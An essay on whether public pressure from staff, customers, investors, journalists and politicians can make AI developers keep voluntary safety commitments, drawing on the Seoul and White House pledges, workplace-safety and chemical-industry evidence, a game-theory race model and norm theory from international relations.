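# Can public pressure enforce AI developers' voluntary safety commitments?

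## What have AI developers promised, and who could hold them to it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some circumstances, stop. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises about future conduct that a developer had no legal duty to make.

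The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. Where no court or regulator can make a company keep its promises, the only others who might are the people whose good opinion it needs: its staff, customers and investors, as well as journalists and politicians.

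### Four kinds of promise

Governments arranged the best-known promises, which are joint pledges. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out. The companies promised:

- to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part;
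- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a trained model;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models;
- to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
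- to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories on their compliance. The September pledge covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, while the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Under the earlier wording, a company that trailed the leaders could release one new model after another without the pledge applying to any of them.

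President Biden told reporters that the commitments were "real" and "concrete" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Within days, Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming anyone to audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found a more basic gap in the companies' promise to red-team their models, because they had not explained how the results would affect release decisions. On a literal reading, a company could keep its promise even if it found a serious danger, reported it and released the model anyway.

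The second large joint pledge partly closed that gap. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each signatory would publish a document explaining how it measures severe risks, which risks it would regard as intolerable and how it would avoid them. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that only one Chinese developer of frontier models, Zhipu, had signed. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic (an American start-up) and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025.

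The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are themselves a second kind of promise. In a framework, a developer sets its own rules for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks as of December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models, and it originally proposed such frameworks.

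Published principles are looser, stating in general terms what a developer will and will not do, usually without tests or thresholds. The standard example is Google's 2018 announcement that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which followed employee protests against a military contract called Project Maven. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts this history through early 2025, when Google removed the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. A more recent example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported on 29 October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and had conceded that its current models did not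 yet fully reflect it. Critics can compare a model's behaviour with the Model Spec, but they will struggle to show that OpenAI has broken a promise, because OpenAI has presented the document as a goal.

Chief executives also make promises in speeches, interviews and press releases. The UK government's Seoul announcement of May 2024 quoted two of them. Peng Zhang of Zhipu called it "imperative" to give priority to robust safety measures, a statement too vague to check. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made a promise that is much easier to check, describing her institute as "committed to open source its large language models".

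### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks consist largely of what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a given precaution if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared with the others includes one for biological weapons.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a system could lead to severe harm. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves it. OpenAI then uses the threat model to set a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which its framework requires some stated action. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The baseline year is fixed because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it,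 each increase might look harmless while the total grew.

Seven of the twelve frameworks include a promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, because a careless test makes a model look weaker than it is. Some developers also leave a margin for safety. For example, Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with alert levels, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Test results are often ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

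If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place, mostly security for the weights and limits on what users can get the model to do. The developer then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. If it releases the model, it normally publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card) that reports the tests and safeguards.

The steps on the ladder differ from company to company. These come from the versions that METR and Bengio and colleagues examined:

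| Framework | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High: capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| | Critical: capabilities that open a new route to severe harm, without precedent | No further development until safeguards and security meet the Critical standard |
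| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stricter standards for security and deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Help with such weapons that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations for security and deployment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | High risk | No release |
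| | Critical risk | Development stops if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Six have both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's has neither.

Developers also revise these texts. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR made the comparison. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its own policy after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Developers now give more attention to the period before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, covers containing models during research and monitoring them in internal use, as well as protecting against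 misuse by the public.

Developers assess their own work at nearly every step. The developer chooses which threats to consider, writes or commissions the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate the decision about safeguards before a release, and no standardised external audits. Most frameworks also lack explicit numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

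### Five questions to ask of a commitment

Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a promise needs to know whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what the developer must then do and by when, and who judges whether the developer has done it.

The most serious promise in the Seoul text is a good test case. It is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Paragraph IV of AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

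It is fairly clear which developers the commitments bind, since the governments published a list of names. But the commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer a few months behind its rivals could argue that its newest model does not qualify.

The trigger is much less settled. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" and from its home government "as appropriate". The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and it asks for examples of intolerable risk, so a company cannot leave its thresholds undefined. But two companies can set very different thresholds and both comply. The word "cannot" is also hard to apply. A developer whose safeguards have failed so far may believe that better ones are a month away, and the clause gives no rule for when to conclude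 that safeguards cannot work.

The commitments do not define either verb in the promise "not to develop or deploy." It is therefore unclear whether a company that has cancelled a public launch may keep using the model internally, or whether it must halt a training run or delete the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks differ on whether they include deletion or only a pause.

The commitments set one firm deadline, the summit in France, for publishing a framework. They set no timetable for the pause. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company might finish developing a model before learning that it should not have developed it.

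Finally, the signatories judge their own risk. Under paragraph IV, a company continues only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking their adherence, so a company may answer that none do. They may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text provides for no penalty.

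A developer would therefore commit an undeniable breach only if it announced that its model had crossed its own threshold, admitted that no safeguard could bring the risk down, and carried on regardless. In any less blatant case, the developer could dispute the threshold or the evidence, most of which it holds. Procedural breaches are easier to prove, such as having no framework, publishing it late, or changing it without giving reasons. Being able to check for these is still of some use. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same announcement, but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

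### Public pressure and legal enforcement

A court or regulator has the legal authority to decide whether someone has broken a rule and to impose a penalty, whether or not anyone else is paying attention. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant in the 2024 New Hampshire primary who used an AI clone of President Biden's voice in automated calls that discouraged people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 statute. He had made no promise, and the commission did not need a public outcry to act.

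Public pressure enforces a promise when a developer keeps it, or goes back to keeping it, because some group would otherwise react in a way that hurts the company. Engineers can resign, customers can leave, and legislators can write a stricter law. Someone usually has to start the process by publicly identifying the breach to make the company change, which scholars of international relations call naming and shaming. The person or group doing so has no power to settle whether a breach took place. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, the consequences were whatever its staff, customers and critics chose to impose. Wildeford's general view is that companies that withdraw from such promises face few immediate repercussions, and possibly none if nobody is watching.

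The two forms of enforcement sometimes overlap. In negligence cases, Wildeford notes, courts often look at what similar companies normally do, so a voluntary practice that spreads through an industry can become evidence against a company that ignored it. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Outside such cases, critics have to persuade an audience that a developer broke its promise, and the developer has three ways to avoid that charge.

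A developer reinterprets a commitment when it keeps the text but claims that the text requires less than others thought. A Seoul signatory might say that "deploy" refers to public release and not to use by its own engineers. A developer relabels when it describes a model, a release or an act so that the commitment does not cover it, perhaps by saying that a new system is not "frontier AI". A developer rewrites a commitment when it openly changes or withdraws it, so that later conduct does not breach it. The Seoul signatories reserved some freedom to do this from the start by stating that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish their reasons.

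## How can public pressure make a company keep a promise?

Breaking a promise doesn't harm a company until other people respond. Suppose a developer has promised to let outside experts test each new model before release, then releases one without outside testing. First, someone has to find out, perhaps an employee, or a reader who notices that the system card doesn't mention outside tests. Other people then have to accept that the release broke the promise, and some may not if the developer replies that the model was only a minor update. Finally, a group that can harm the company has to react, and the reaction has to do real damage. A week of angry posts may do none, while the loss of a research team could delay the company's next model by months.

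### When a breach does not pay

A company that foresees these steps may keep its promise in order to avoid them. If it cares only about money, it will do so when

p × q × C > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, q is the chance that audiences then agree it was a breach, C is the penalty they would impose, and G is what the company gains by breaking the promise. The three terms on the left are multiplied because each step depends on the one before, so if any term is close to zero, the expected penalty is too.

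In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain $100 million by breaking its promise and launching early, but would lose $400 million if its audiences concluded that it had broken its word. There is an 80% chance that someone detects the breach, and q is the chance that audiences then reach that conclusion. If the promise is clear and q is 0.9, the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.9 × $400 million, or $288 million, so the breach does not pay. If the promise is vague and q is only 0.25, the expected cost drops to $80 million and the breach pays, even though detection is just as likely and a proven breach would cost just as much. The breach pays whenever q is below about 0.31.

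A developer can therefore escape most of the penalty without hiding anything if it can make the breach debatable. Reinterpretation and relabelling both lower q. Rewriting the commitment removes the breach altogether, although audiences may still punish the developer for the rewrite.

G can also change quickly. If a rival is about to launch a better model, the gain from skipping a test might rise from $100 million to $300 million, and then even the clear promise would fail. A company's record of keeping a promise in quiet years is weak evidence of what it will do under competitive pressure.

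Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so a company acts on its own guesses about them. Executives also care about more than money. Naming and shaming is also meant to embarrass the wrongdoer, according to *Shaming and Compliance*. The people who run a company can feel embarrassed, and some of them will keep a promise even at a financial loss.

### What each audience can withhold

Staff can resign, refuse to join a project or warn friends against taking a job at the company. They also affect whether a broken promise is detected, since they are often the only people who know which tests the company skipped.

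Customers can stop buying a company's products. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child found that the campaigns of the 1990s against American clothing companies whose suppliers ran sweatshops lowered sales at specialised clothing and footwear brands (Ohio State University, *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists*, 2014). Soule (2021), in slides on protests against companies, puts the fall in sales at 4.7%. She also reports that a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras cost Fruit of the Loom $50 million in sales.

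Some evidence suggests that the sweatshop campaigns changed conditions as well as sales. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in Indonesia before and after campaigns began in their region or sector, and found large real wage increases at the targeted firms. However, *Moving Up or Moving Out*, an earlier paper on the same campaigns, attributed a 50% rise in real wages both to the campaigns and to a doubling of the minimum wage, which was partly a result of US government pressure.

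Investors can withhold capital or push down the share price by selling. Sinha (2019), in *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms' Stock Performance*, examined 7,729 occasions between 2010 and 2015 on which non-governmental organisations (NGOs) targeted one of 405 listed American companies. Around these events, the companies' stock returns were on average 0.1% lower than a standard pricing model predicted. Environmental campaigns lowered returns by 0.26%, while campaigns on other issues had no statistically significant effect. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.1% is $100 million, which may be small compared with the profit from an early launch.

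Investors may react this way even if they don't care about the issue themselves. As Sinha explains, they may expect other investors to sell, or expect new regulation, lawsuits or boycotts, or they may take the scandal as a sign of poor management. They may also distrust the accuser. Sinha cites Capelle-Blancard and Petit, who found that bad news about companies' social and environmental conduct lowered stock prices, but news spread by NGOs had no identifiable effect. They suggested that investors discount news from NGOs because NGOs have a political agenda. A privately held developer has no daily share price, so its investors can punish it only when it next needs money.

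Companies often make voluntary commitments partly to persuade legislators that stricter laws are unnecessary, and breaking one weakens that argument. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023), published a few days after the White House pledge of July 2023, warned that toothless self-regulation would anger members of Congress and regulators, and might lead them to write bad rules. It called on the companies to set deadlines, accept independent audits and agree consequences for failure with civil society groups. Each of these steps would make a breach easier to see or prove.

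Journalists buy little from a developer and do not fund it, so they can put little direct pressure on it. They can withhold favourable coverage, but they mainly influence whether other audiences hear about a breach and believe it happened. Activists know they depend on this coverage, and Sinha found that NGOs launched fewer campaigns on days when big political stories, such as elections, filled the American television news.

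### Evidence from workplace safety

The clearest evidence that publicity changes what companies do comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009 it began issuing press releases to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA would normally publicise only the larger penalty. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies could not try to stay just below it. Johnson could therefore attribute differences in what happened near plants on either side of the cutoff to publicity. He looked mainly at other workplaces in the same industry and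 area, whose managers were likely to have seen the coverage.

After OSHA issued a press release naming a plant, other workplaces within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports smaller reductions over wider areas, of about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

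Johnson then examined who made the publicity harmful to companies. He measured union strength by the share of workers in the county who belonged to a union and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which stops unions from making every worker pay fees. On both measures, workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. The likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions or higher pay, but they need bargaining power to use it. In the deterrence condition, C was close to zero where workers lacked that power, even when a violation was well publicised and undisputed.

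Press coverage mattered as well. In later slides, Johnson (2022) reported larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers.

Public pressure was more likely to work in this case than against an AI developer, for two reasons. First, OSHA's inspectors had already found that the named company broke the law, so q was close to one. Second, some managers may have made improvements because the press release reminded them that OSHA might inspect them next, not because they feared public opinion. Johnson raises this possibility, though it does not easily explain why the effect depended on unions. Even so, the study cannot show what publicity would achieve without a regulator behind it. AI researchers seldom belong to unions, but many have bargaining power because they are hard to replace.

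### Evidence from the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is a closer match for AI safety frameworks because no regulator enforced its members' promises. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was collapsing. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

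*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The code on pollution required ongoing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members also graded their own progress, and the chief executive signed the report. The industry association could expel a member but never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on embarrassment, for instance by revealing a company's poor performance to other chief executives behind closed doors.

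King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. Federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved no faster than non-members in any of the statistical models. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it would be rash to conclude that the programme made its members worse.

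King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performers. Because good and bad companies had signed the same codes, outsiders found it harder to tell which ones deserved criticism. A poor performer could join, look respectable and face less pressure.

Public pressure may still have worked on the industry as a whole. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and that Lenox attributed this improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The programme may have drawn attention to companies that had not joined, and these may have improved faster as a result.

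The nuclear power industry did better with its own self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but King and Lenox point out that it had a government regulator behind it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or NGOs. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King later argued similarly that the more successful programmes discipline their members through NGOs or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002 the chemical association had introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

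The researchers could tell that Responsible Care had failed only because a law made factories publish their emissions. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, because developers run most of the tests of their own models and choose much of what they publish.

### A model of promises in an AI race

Competitors are another possible source of pressure. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study what happens when rivals can promise one another to develop AI safely and punish those who break the promise.

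In their model, two teams race to build a product that will dominate a market. In each round, each team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and has a speed of 1, while unsafe work has a higher speed, s. The first team to finish takes a large prize, or the two share it if they finish together. But a winner that worked unsafely runs some risk of a disaster in which it loses all its gains. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and calculated which strategies would prevail in the long run.

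The outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep it only if no disaster happens. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when s × (1 − risk) is less than 1. In the main example s is 1.5, so mutual safety is better when the risk is above one third. Above about 78%, teams learn to work safely without any agreement. Between one third and about 78%, they face a dilemma, because both would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to cut corners.

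The researchers then allowed the teams to make a safety agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it. This produced five strategies:

| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other team also accepts, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it cheats |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe, but openly |
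| PS | Yes | Safe if the other team also accepts, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |

In the dilemma range, the agreement needs punishment to work. At a disaster risk of 50%, and ignoring small earnings along the way, a team that cheats a safe partner can expect about 75 units per round, while two teams that keep their word earn 50 each. If nobody punishes cheating, other players will copy it.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. When punishment is efficient, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's falls from 1 to 0.7, which puts the punisher ahead. When punishment is inefficient, both lose 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. Han and colleagues found that cheats can survive in the population under these conditions, and proposed damaging the violator's public reputation as one solution. They found similar benefits when an outside institution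 did the punishing.

A team cannot gain much by refusing to sign, either, because teams that would have kept the agreement also work unsafely when they face one that refuses. In the model, the option to refuse is useful when the risk of disaster is low, because punishing every unsafe team would hold back innovation that would benefit both teams.

These results are less encouraging for AI developers' existing promises than the paper's title might imply. Teams in the model join voluntarily, but punishers then see every breach and always agree on what counts as one, so p and q are both effectively 1. Han and colleagues also suggest using legal contracts to make teams comply, but few public pledges provide for such contracts. The model counts only the harm a disaster does to the team that caused it. If an AI accident also harmed the public, unsafe work could be bad for society at risk levels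 where the model treats it as desirable.

### Does criticism discourage promises?

Criticising companies for breaking promises may discourage them from making any, because a company that has promised nothing cannot be accused of breaking its word. When the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argued in its newsletter that voluntary commitments were insufficient, a reader raised a version of this objection in a comment. The reader agreed that legislation would be much stronger, and that existing safety frameworks probably would not prevent bad outcomes even if companies followed them perfectly. But the reader argued that companies have little reason to adopt a framework if critics respond that it meant nothing and immediately ask for something else.

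Bartley and Child's later work on the sweatshop campaigns gives the objection some support. They studied which of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies activists targeted between 1993 and 2000. Activists could credibly have accused nearly all of them of benefiting from sweatshops but named only a few, Ohio State University reported. Size, a famous brand and a good reputation each made a company more likely to be targeted, and a company with all three was almost certain to be. Having a social responsibility programme also increased the likelihood, according to The Society Pages, and companies targeted once were more likely to be targeted again. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a little-known company that "hasn't promised to make the world a better place" makes a poor target. Some of the worst employers escaped attention because they had no reputation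 to damage.

The same commenter also argued that companies face consequences for breaking voluntary commitments. A company that abandons one looks hypocritical and untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own employees. It may face legal claims if it used the promise to advertise a product or reassure shareholders. By then it may also have created teams and procedures that are hard to dismantle. The commenter drew on experience of other industries but gave no examples. A second reader replied that patience is also risky, because companies that move slowly may not adopt stronger measures in time.

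The disagreement is easier to resolve if the deterrence condition also includes R, the benefit a company gets from making a promise in the first place, such as public goodwill or easier recruitment. Compared with making no promise, a company that promises and keeps its word gains R − G, and one that promises and breaks its word gains R − (p × q × C). The table uses the earlier invented figures, with invented values for R, in millions of dollars:

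| Situation | R | q | Promise and keep | Promise and break | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences value promises and recognise breaches | 120 | 0.9 | +20 | −168 | Promise and keep |
| Audiences value promises but dispute breaches | 120 | 0.25 | +20 | +40 | Promise and break |
| Audiences dismiss promises but recognise breaches | 60 | 0.9 | −40 | −228 | Make no promise |

Criticizing a clear breach raises q and makes honest promises the better choice, but treating every promise as worthless lowers R and can deter a company that would have kept its promise from making one. Critics can avoid some of that damage by crediting companies that keep their promises and putting more pressure on those that make none. Companies that make no promises are harder to pressure because critics have no public commitment to cite, so critics will usually have to argue for a law instead.

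## How have non-binding promises come to constrain states?

Governments often make promises that no court can force them to keep, and sometimes they keep them anyway. Scholars of international relations have long tried to explain why. Four influential accounts appeared between 1998 and 2001, and in all of them critics use a government's own commitments, or the standards of its peers, against it. They differ on how this changes the government. Its leaders may come to believe in what they promised, or they may only calculate that open hypocrisy would do them too much harm.

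### Allies abroad

A repressive government can usually ignore its critics at home. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) describes a way round this, called the boomerang pattern. A local group sends evidence of abuses, including first-hand testimony, to organisations in other countries. Those organisations publicise the evidence and lobby their own governments to press the repressive one. They have access to people whose money or approval that government needs, so it can give in to the pressure even if its views haven't changed.

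*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations launch after meeting resistance to an international policy, with local groups brought in only later. Outsiders have less reason to assume that such a campaign represents local interests.

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink built the boomerang into a longer sequence, the spiral model, which has five stages:

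1. **Repression.** The government silences its opponents, while activists gather information and try to attract attention abroad.
2. **Denial.** Foreign critics condemn the abuses, and the government rejects their right to judge it.
3. **Tactical concessions.** The government makes cosmetic changes to quieten the critics, perhaps by freeing a few prisoners.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and accepts that the norm applies to it.
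5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials follow the norm as a matter of routine.

The government's reasons change over time. Its first concessions are calculated, but they give the domestic opposition more room to organise. Once the government starts to defend its record in the language of human rights, it also finds it harder to dismiss arguments about whether it respects those rights. By the last stage, officials comply largely out of habit. A government can also get stuck or turn back. Backlash is a particular risk in the third stage, because a stronger opposition may provoke a new round of violence.

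Many governments sign human rights treaties and continue to violate them. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink's 2013 sequel, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, therefore asks when commitment leads to compliance, and extends the question to corporations and other private actors. Compliance depends partly on how vulnerable the target of pressure is, both materially, if it needs outsiders' money or trade, and socially, if it cares what they think. It also depends on whether the target is able to comply. A government that does not control its own police may fail to stop torture even if criticism embarrasses its leaders.

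### How a norm spreads

Pressure on one government is stronger when most others already accept the standard. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as liberal states, and described three stages in a norm's development.

"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages by which norms spread among states. First, campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some governments to adopt a norm. One such campaigner was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention, which protected medical staff and the wounded in war. Once enough governments have accepted a norm, it reaches a tipping point and "cascades", with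 others joining largely because their peers have. Finally, governments internalise the norm and stop debating whether to comply.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty states, about a third of those then existing, adopted it, all under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries whose governments faced no such pressure. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. About 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had accepted the treaty by December.

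Belief matters most at the beginning of this process, when campaigners have little to offer except arguments, and at the end, when governments take the norm for granted. During the cascade, leaders mainly want their governments to look legitimate and to belong among their peers. They also want to be well regarded and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that campaigners who publicise the gap between a leader's words and actions create psychological discomfort, which the leader can relieve by changing either behaviour or attitude.

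A norm can affect even a government that violates it. When Finnemore and Sikkink were writing, the United States still used landmines in South Korea, but American officials felt obliged to explain why, which they would not have needed to do without a norm against landmines.

The theory describes norm cascades better than it predicts them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip, or how to tell in advance where and when they would. Many norms never reach a tipping point. A powerful campaign against alcohol failed to do so, although many of its organisers had also organised the successful campaign for women's suffrage.

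Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms seem to have more effect than ambiguous ones. They also cite Keck and Sikkink's argument that campaigns spread easily when they concern physical harm to vulnerable people, especially if the causal chain is short. By that reasoning, a skipped safety test at an AI company is hard to campaign against, because many other things have to go wrong before the omission injures anyone.

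### Rhetorical entrapment

Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) explains how a promise can constrain a government that never comes to believe in it. It assumes that governments care about their standing in a community of states but pursue their own interests in particular decisions. They endorse the community's principles when this is useful or requires nothing of them, and other members can later quote those endorsements to them. A government may then give way, out of shame at its inconsistency if it was sincere or concern for its reputation if it was cynical. This is rhetorical entrapment, in which a government is held to a position because it has publicly endorsed the principle behind it.

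The government can resist by reinterpreting the principle, denying that it applies, or citing a conflicting principle. These defences are harder to use when the principle is clear, or when they contradict what the government has said before.

Schimmelfennig studies the European Union's eastward enlargement. After communist rule ended in Central and Eastern Europe, countries such as Hungary and Poland wanted to join what was then the European Community. Of its twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany favoured an early and firm commitment to admitting them. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland stood to lose subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that enlargement would shift power towards Germany. Estimates of how much the Community's budget would grow under unchanged spending policies ranged from 20% to two-thirds.

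The applicants had little to bargain with. The EU accounted for about 40–65% of most applicants' total trade, while they accounted for no more than 5%, on average, of EU members' external trade. The first applicants signed association agreements in December 1991. These gave them freer trade in industrial goods but kept protection for farm products, textiles and steel, where they were most competitive. The agreements recognised membership as the applicants' objective, but not as the Community's.

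But the Community's founding treaty of the 1950s allowed any European state to apply, and West European leaders had regularly spoken of uniting the whole continent. These statements committed them to little in practice during the Cold War, when nobody could act on them. After 1989 the applicants took them literally. They pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite economic problems. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, told members that it was "no good making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" if they opposed trade concessions on Monday.

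The reluctant governments could not reject the principle of a united, democratic Europe without undermining the basis of their own membership. Some argued that new members would hold back closer integration. This was a plausible objection to the British position, since the Conservative government seemed to want a larger Community partly because it would be looser. The objection did not work against Germany, which wanted both enlargement and integration.

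Supporters of enlargement also asked for small steps that were easy to accept at the time. The Commission exceeded its instructions by adding a line to the draft association agreements saying that they would help the applicants towards membership, and no government formally objected. In 1991 France signed treaties that supported the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, while still obstructing a commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word, which made it more embarrassing for France to back out.

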